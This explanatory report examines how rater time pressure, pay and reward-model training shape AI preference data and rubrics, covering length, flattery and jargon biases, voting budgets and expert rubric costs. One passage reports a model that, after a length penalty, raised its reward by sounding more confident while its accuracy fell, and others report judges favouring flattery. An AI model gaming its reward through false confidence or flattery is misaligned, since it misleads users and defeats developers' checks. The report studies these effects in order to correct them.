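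The 2020 raters also provide some evidence against the shortcut explanation. On news articles, they still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues worried that this was a mistake, so they checked 143 of the judgments and found 20 in which raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because the writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten added information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable.

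So the 2019 raters may have had good reasons for preferring copied text on news articles too. Reddit posts are a better test. In 2019, raters preferred a post's first three sentences to its human-written summary 97 percent of the time, but in 2020, copied sentences did poorly. The raters' new working conditions could explain the reversal, but Stiennon and colleagues had also removed many poor human-written summaries from the dataset, which would have made copied sentences look worse by comparison.

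After all these changes, raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models learned to write close to the maximum length. When OpenAI adjusted for length, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred its larger model's summary to the human-written one fell from 70 to 65 percent. The raters were paid by the hour and closely supervised, so haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Longer summaries often cover more of the post, and raters could reasonably value that.

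The reward model then amplified the preference. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then compared the reward model's choices with other people's.

| Edit that improved the summary | People preferred the edited version | Reward model preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Made it longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made it shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

People were somewhat less likely to recognize an improvement when it shortened the summary, and the reward model was much less likely to.

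### Length, formatting and flattery in newer reward models

More recent reward models show similar biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested four open reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges. They had an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible. For example, it padded a sentence about the benefits of exercise, turned it into a numbered list, or filled it with praise for the user's question. The researchers then counted how often each reward model and chatbot preferred the altered answer, and compared its choices with the majority vote of three people.

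Models preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. Across all five features, which also included jargon and vagueness, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases. On average, the features correlated positively with a strong reward model's preferences (+0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

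The overall average hides large differences between features. Reward models favored lists about as much as people did. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers had a list, annotators had chosen that one 65.5 percent of the time. The reward models also favored flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time, whereas the chatbot judges favored them about 75 to 85 percent of the time. The reward models' choices differed most from people's on jargon and vagueness. Annotators had chosen the answer with jargon in only 54.4 percent of the training pairs where only one answer had it, yet the reward models' choices on jargon differed from people's more than half the time.

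These results point to different causes. For lists, the bias in the reward models resembles the one in the labels. For jargon, a slight lean in the labels seems to have grown much stronger during training. Neither result shows whether the annotators were in a hurry. The training data combined several existing datasets, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not study the conditions under which people had labeled them.

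Even the human judgments in the study came from quick, paid work. For four of the five features, the researchers paid participants on Prolific $1 per comparison and expected each one to take three to four minutes. Participants had to justify their choices, and the researchers warned them that careless work would be rejected. People with more time might have liked padding and jargon even less, in which case the reward models would match human preferences less closely.

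The flattery test can't reveal much about time pressure either, because it used opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and extra time wouldn't help a rater look up a right answer. In a better test, a user would insist that an Ohio landlord has 45 days, and raters would choose between an answer that politely agrees and one that corrects the mistake. If raters with more time chose the correction more often, hurried labels would be contributing to flattery.

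Developers now have several sets of test pairs for these biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses one that covers length, authority, assertiveness and flattery, among other features. It builds another from human votes, keeping only pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30 percent longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will do badly on these pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and tests whether reward models favor answers with more paragraphs.

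### Why correcting the scores may not be enough

If a reward model favors long answers, the developer can subtract points for length instead of collecting better labels. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training a small Llama model with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. They used

adjusted score = original score − λ × (number of tokens/100)

where a token is a word or part of a word. With λ set to 4, for example, each additional 100 tokens cost an answer four points.

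The length penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also began to sound more confident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both effects. The model could no longer increase its reward by writing longer answers, so it learned to do so by sounding more confident.

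Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none had enough published evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of replacing it with another. Most developers test a correction on a fixed set of answers, but a chatbot keeps writing new ones during training. The researchers recommend training a chatbot against the corrected reward model, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and accuracy of its answers together.

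Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated bias. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. They attribute the increase to overcorrection, since the models had already favored flattery slightly less than people did.

For the deposit question, a length penalty might move A above B, but it would also favor a short answer that gave 45 days over a long one that gave 30. The labels must contain some information about which deadline is right, and raters can provide it only if they have time to look it up.

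### Separating haste from taste and training

None of these studies compares reward models trained on labels that people made under different timers or pay schemes. The closest is a proposal by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), who argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress and other working conditions could change what raters reward. Effects that differ from one rater to the next average out, but if many raters work under the same conditions for a long time and their judgments shift in the same direction, the reward model learns the shift.

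That argument would apply to a shared timer, although Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on distress and on chatbots that become too emotionally intense. They present it as a hypothesis and note little direct evidence of psychological strain in preference rating. They add that outsiders can't easily test it because preference datasets usually record the prompt, the answers and the choice, but not how long the rater spent, how many tasks the rater had already done or when the rater last took a break.

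A developer with those records could start with the method that Stiennon and colleagues used to adjust for length. They fitted a model to the raters' choices that was roughly

log-odds of choosing A = difference in quality + b × ln(length of A/length of B)

Here b measures how strongly length sways raters. The developer could estimate b separately for labels made under different timers. If b were 1 under a five-minute timer, an answer twice as long as an equally good one would win 67 percent of the time. If b were 0.2 under a 15-minute timer, the longer answer would win only 53 percent of the time.

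The developer should have raters label the same comparisons under different time limits, assigned at random. Splitting existing labels into fast and slow ones would be misleading, because raters spend longer on harder comparisons and longer answers. The developer could then train a reward model on the labels from each time limit and test the models on pairs with planted errors. Stiennon and colleagues found that chance differences in training affect how well a reward model performs, so the developer should train several models for each time limit and compare the averages.

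| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters with more time favor length less, and so do the reward models trained on their labels | Haste |
| Raters favor length equally at every time limit, and so do experts who have checked the facts | A real preference for longer answers |
| Both groups of reward models favor length more than their raters did | The training method |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The 2020 summarization project found that well-supervised hourly raters preferred longer summaries and that the reward model preferred them more strongly, so at least part of the length bias there probably came from the raters' taste and the model's training. Factual errors are a better place to look for an effect of haste. For example, no reasonable rater who had checked a legal deadline against the statute would prefer the wrong date.

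A developer can also watch for such an effect during ordinary work. Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches and tracked how often raters preferred one to the other, to check whether standards were drifting. The rate stayed roughly constant. If a vendor cut its timer from 30 minutes to 15 and raters making similar repeated comparisons chose longer answers more often that week, the developer would have good reason to test the timer's effect before training on the new labels.

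## Dividing a fixed budget between more ratings and more careful ones

A developer that lengthens its timer from 5 to 15 minutes has to spend more or collect fewer ratings. At $30 an hour, one 15-minute rating costs $7.50, and the same money buys three 5-minute ratings. The developer can use all three on one comparison and take the majority's choice, or spread them over three comparisons.

### Three quick ratings or one careful one

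If each quick rater is right with probability p, then

chance that a majority of three is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three raters are right, and the second covers the case where exactly two are. The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

| Comparison | One quick rater | Majority of three quick raters | One careful rater | Better use of $7.50 |
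|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick raters do well | 75% | 84% | 80% | Three quick ratings |
| Some facts need checking | 65% | 72% | 80% | One careful rating |
| Ohio deposit, with a hidden error | 42.5% | 39% | 65% | One careful rating |

The last row uses the earlier rates for the deposit question, where 30 percent of hurried raters and 60 percent of unhurried ones spot the error. Hurried raters fall short of the 40 percent needed for the right answer to win, so having them vote makes the result worse. The problem in the middle row is easier to overlook. Quick raters there do better than chance and voting helps them, but a careful rater still does better for the same money. The three quick raters would each have to be right about 71 percent of the time for their vote to match a careful rater who is right 80 percent of the time.

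A developer can also get the majority's choice for less than $7.50 by buying the third rating only when the first two disagree. In the first row that happens 37.5 percent of the time, so the average cost falls to $5.94 with no loss of accuracy. The same method is risky on the deposit question, because when two hurried raters agree there, they are wrong about 65 percent of the time, and the developer doesn't buy another rating to check.

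The calculation's weakest assumption is that raters err independently. The three raters in the first row might all react the same way to a citation or to an answer's length on some share of comparisons, and err independently on the rest. If that share exceeds 47 percent, the majority is right less than 80 percent of the time, and the careful rater is the better use of the budget.

### How much voting helped at OpenAI

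Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of voting in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. On comparisons that enough people had labeled, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the most common choice among three raters agreed 77 percent of the time. The formula predicts about 81 percent for three raters, so voting gained five points instead of the predicted nine.

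Shared shortcuts could explain the shortfall, but so could a mix of easy and hard comparisons. If raters were right 94 percent of the time on half the comparisons and guessed on the other half, one rater would be right 72 percent of the time and a majority of three only about 74 percent.

The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time on another set of comparisons. If raters and researchers all made independent errors about a single right answer, those agreement rates would imply that a rater is right about 82 percent of the time and a researcher about 84 percent. A majority of three raters would then be right 92 percent of the time but would match a given researcher only 78 percent of the time, close to the measured 77. The shortfall from the simple prediction therefore doesn't show that the raters shared a bias.

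### Why one label per comparison can be reasonable

Despite the gain from voting, Stiennon and colleagues usually bought only one label per comparison so they could cover as many comparisons as possible. That makes sense for training because a reward model can average out random errors across comparisons.

A rough way to price this is to ask how many labels it takes to establish which kind of answer people prefer. That number is proportional to

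p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)²

This comes to 4.2 at 72 percent and 2.4 at 77 percent. One vote of three is therefore worth about 1.7 single labels but requires three. Separate comparisons also give the reward model more prompts to learn from.

By the same measure, one careful label has to be right about 85 percent of the time to be worth three quick labels that are each right 75 percent of the time.

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) provides similar evidence from search engines. When the number of labels was fixed, marking one relevant passage for every query produced better top results than marking several passages for fewer queries. This is only an analogy, because the labels came from AI models and marking several passages for one query isn't the same as collecting several opinions on one comparison.

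Filtering out weak raters can also discard useful labels, which may be why it didn't help Stiennon and colleagues. In a simple count of votes, adding a weaker rater's labels improves the result if that rater's margin over chance is more than about half the average rater's. OpenAI's raters agreed with the researchers about 73 percent of the time on average, which puts the cutoff at around 62 percent. Even the least proficient raters agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, so their labels were worth keeping, though less useful than other people's. But removing a rater should help if that person follows a shortcut that gives the wrong answer most of the time.

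To get better labels for testing, Stiennon and colleagues chose among reward models using only comparisons on which raters had been confident. They set the confidence cutoff separately for each rater so that these labels would agree with the researchers about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Such discussion is too expensive for 65,000 training comparisons but affordable for a few hundred test items. A developer with little money for careful ratings should probably spend it on the test set first, since a bad test set can hide any other mistake.

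*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends that when human labels are scarce, raters pick the best of N answers instead of comparing two random ones. The reward model then learns from the chosen answer paired with another. The paper counts finding the best as at most log₂N comparisons, or three for eight answers. But three is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament of eight, which takes seven comparisons. Picking the best of eight images may still be quick, but picking the best of eight legal answers could use up the budget the method is supposed to save.

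### How Skywork divided the work between people and AI

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the most detailed public account of a mixed budget. It describes a project that gathered 40 million existing comparisons from public datasets, nearly all with prompts or answers written by AI models, and tried to find out which labels were reliable.

People worked only in the first stage, which had eight rounds. For each comparison, AI models first described the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators corrected these descriptions and chose the better answer. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves.

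The researchers had AI models label a larger set of comparisons, trained a reward model on it, and tested that model against the human labels. They then retrieved unlabeled comparisons similar to those in the test, up to eight for each one the model got wrong but only one for each it got right with 90 percent confidence. AI models labeled these new comparisons after seeing similar examples that people had judged.

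In the second stage, software filtered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human help. One of the reward models it used was trained only on human-verified labels. The software kept 26 million comparisons. In an experimental version, the researchers also trained on the other 14 million with their labels reversed.

The paper says that fewer than 500,000 comparisons went through full human verification. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, the total would be nearer 100,000. Each comparison cost between 10 and 70 cents. At 70 cents for a five-minute comparison, the rate would be $8.40 an hour, far below the $30 assumed above. Some of the paper's authors also labeled comparisons without pay, so a company that paid everyone would probably spend more.

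### What the Skywork experiments say about quality and volume

In the experiment most relevant to time limits, the same annotators judged three sets of comparisons using three ways of working. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of results and averaged its scores on several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
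| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written descriptions and criteria | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search, AI tools and the full checking rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before annotation, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. Annotators who just read two answers and chose one, as many commercial raters do, improved the reward model very little, if at all. The researchers didn't report how long each way of working took, so the experiment can't show how much a dollar of extra checking improves the reward model.

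In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons produced almost no gain. Training on about 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8 percent of the collection, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

AI checking without human examples also leveled off. After eight rounds it had raised the average score to 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the same kind of filtering guided by people. Reversing the labels that failed the check raised the human-guided score to 83.0 but barely changed the AI-only score.

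These results favor quality over volume, but the larger datasets consisted mostly of AI-written answers with labels of uncertain origin, rather than ratings from people working under a five-minute timer. The results give developers a reason to be wary of unchecked labels, but they don't compare fast human raters with slow ones.

The paper also measured how often different methods matched its human-verified labels. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched them 81 percent of the time, AI models alone 75 percent, and the full combination of people and AI 93 percent. The combination has an advantage because the verified labels came from people using AI tools. Even so, the gap between 81 and 93 percent suggests how much accuracy a developer may lose by banning AI assistance without allowing more time for ordinary research.

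The paper's budgeting advice includes a plan that exceeds its own budget. The budget is $50,000, with human labels at 50 cents each, AI labels guided by human examples at 5 cents, and automatic checks at 1 cent. The plan spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels and several million automatic checks. But the AI labels alone cost $25,000, which leaves nothing for the checks. The budget would cover 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided AI labels and 1.5 million automatic checks. If a careful human rating costs $7.50, the first $25,000 would buy only about 3,300 labels, so the plan depends heavily on what the developer thinks a careful label costs.

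### What a rubric saves

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used AI graders to apply one specialist's rubric to any number of answers, to avoid paying for the same check repeatedly.

*PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for professional questions, shows what such a list looks like. Each criterion tests one thing, a reader can mark it true or false, and it carries a weight from −10 to 10. A lawyer might write this for the Ohio deposit question:

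| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the deadline as 30 days | +10 | True | False |
| Gives any other deadline | −8 | False | True |
| Explains which deductions a landlord may make | +5 | False | True |
| Total | | 10 | −3 |

The grader doesn't have to open the state code because the lawyer has already consulted it. Answer B gets no credit for its citation, and its useful paragraphs on deductions don't make up for the wrong date.

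The savings can be large. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each rubric took an average of 17.7 minutes, which at $100 an hour costs $29.50, about as much as four careful comparisons at $7.50 each. If a developer used one of these rubrics to score 1,000 answers during training, the labor cost would be about 3 cents an answer.

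But a rubric covers only one prompt, while a reward model can score answers to prompts that no rater has seen, so a developer has to buy many rubrics. Some take much longer to write. Specialists who contributed to *ProfBench* (2025) spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. They wrote a difficult prompt and 15 to 60 criteria, then graded three answers and justified every mark. At $100 an hour, one task would cost as much as 130 to 270 careful comparisons. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). That survey calls the cost of expert rubrics prohibitive and says it is pushing developers toward automatic ones.

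An AI model wrote rubrics for the clinical study at about 2 cents each, less than a thousandth of what the clinicians' rubrics cost. But this brings back the original problem, because a model that wrongly puts the Ohio deadline at 45 days may write a rubric that rewards that answer.

### What moves to the rubric writer

A rubric writer has to anticipate what future answers will get right and wrong, whereas a rater compares answers that already exist. The writer also has to decide how much each point matters and look up every fact the grader will need. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, requires that a grader be able to apply each criterion without consulting outside material, so the writer has to do all of that research.

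Mistakes in a rubric also affect more scores than mistakes in preference labels. One wrong label affects one comparison, and other labels may outvote it, but if a rubric gives the wrong deadline, every answer to that prompt gets the wrong score, and usually no human reads those answers. A rubric can also fail to cover some errors. Under the rubric above, an answer that gave 30 days but invented a $500 filing fee would still score 10.

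So a second reader matters more here than in ordinary rating. At ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4 percent of the specialists' criteria as needing improvement at some stage of drafting. At PRBench, an independent expert agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria in the finished rubrics. Both projects paid to have the criteria checked before the rubrics were final.

Other projects let AI write the first draft. In *Xpertbench* (2026), specialists revised AI drafts, a second specialist reviewed each one, and senior experts spot-checked about 30 percent of tasks. Starting from an AI draft saves time, but people in the fact-checking studies tended to accept an AI model's reasoning when it was wrong, and a specialist in a hurry could likewise accept a draft that is plausible but wrong.

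In *PPT-Eval* (2026), six experts spent about 150 hours developing rubrics for PowerPoint tasks, again starting from AI drafts. For 30 of the tasks, they then made two to four presentations at known levels of completion, from no progress upward, checked whether the rubrics scored them as expected, and fixed the problems they found. This is a better test than asking whether experts approve of a rubric, and it is similar to testing raters by planting errors in answers.

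### Whether pay and time pressure return

Rubric writers work under the same pay schemes as raters and have the same incentives. LexRubric paid legal experts a flat $44.10 to $73.50, depending on difficulty, for each reference answer and rubric they wrote. An expert who took three hours to check the law earned $14.70 to $24.50 an hour, a third of the hourly pay for finishing the same work in one hour. LexRubric had a different expert work on each item in each of three rounds, which gives some protection against haste. ProfBench paid its specialists by the hour, often at a higher rate than they would earn in a full-time job.

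Commercial work seems to be much less comfortable. Dzieza's Verge investigation appeared in English as *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, according to Almost Social (2026), and 科技迷M gives a long Chinese version. Labs sometimes want rubrics only for problems their models can't yet solve, so the writer first has to find one. Katya's third project added this requirement but no extra time. The retail expert whose limit fell from eight hours to three and a half was doing similar work, trying to make a model fail at building an inventory dashboard.

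Mimi, a television writer, heard for five weeks that her project was about to start. When it did, she had to do more in less time. Another worker described several consecutive days of 16-hour shifts, in which one team invented a company's files for a second team to use in testing a model and writing rubrics. When managers announced new tasks at 7 p.m. on one project, a worker asked on Slack how long they would last. In the passage Almost Social quotes, the next message was "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." Nobody answered, so the workers traded tips for staying awake.

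High pay doesn't remove the pressure. Mercor has offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, but everyone it hires must install time-tracking software. These accounts come from only a few dozen workers, but they show that a developer can replace hurried raters with hurried rubric writers, whose mistakes affect far more answers.

### A short audit list

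A developer or outside auditor can check a collection of ratings or rubrics by asking the vendor for five records.

| Record | What to ask for | What calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Time distribution | Time spent on every task, by subject and length, plus an untimed sample | Many submissions just before the limit, or long answers that take no longer than short ones |
| Pay at each link | What the developer pays the vendor, what the vendor pays the worker, and the effective hourly wage after unpaid reading and waiting | A vendor paid per task whose workers are paid by the hour, or any unpaid overtime |
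| Catch rate on planted errors | Share of wrong answers caught and of correct answers rejected, at the usual pay and time limit | A catch rate that rises sharply when workers get more time |
| Skip rate | Skipped, expired and reassigned tasks, by subject and length | Skips concentrated in long or technical tasks, or almost none where workers lack the expertise |
| Share checked twice | Share of tasks that a second person did without seeing the first result, and how often the two disagreed | No second checks, or near-perfect agreement along with a low catch rate |

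For the last record, one benchmark is OpenAI's 2020 project, in which 10 to 20 percent of each rater's comparisons came from a pool that other raters also labeled.
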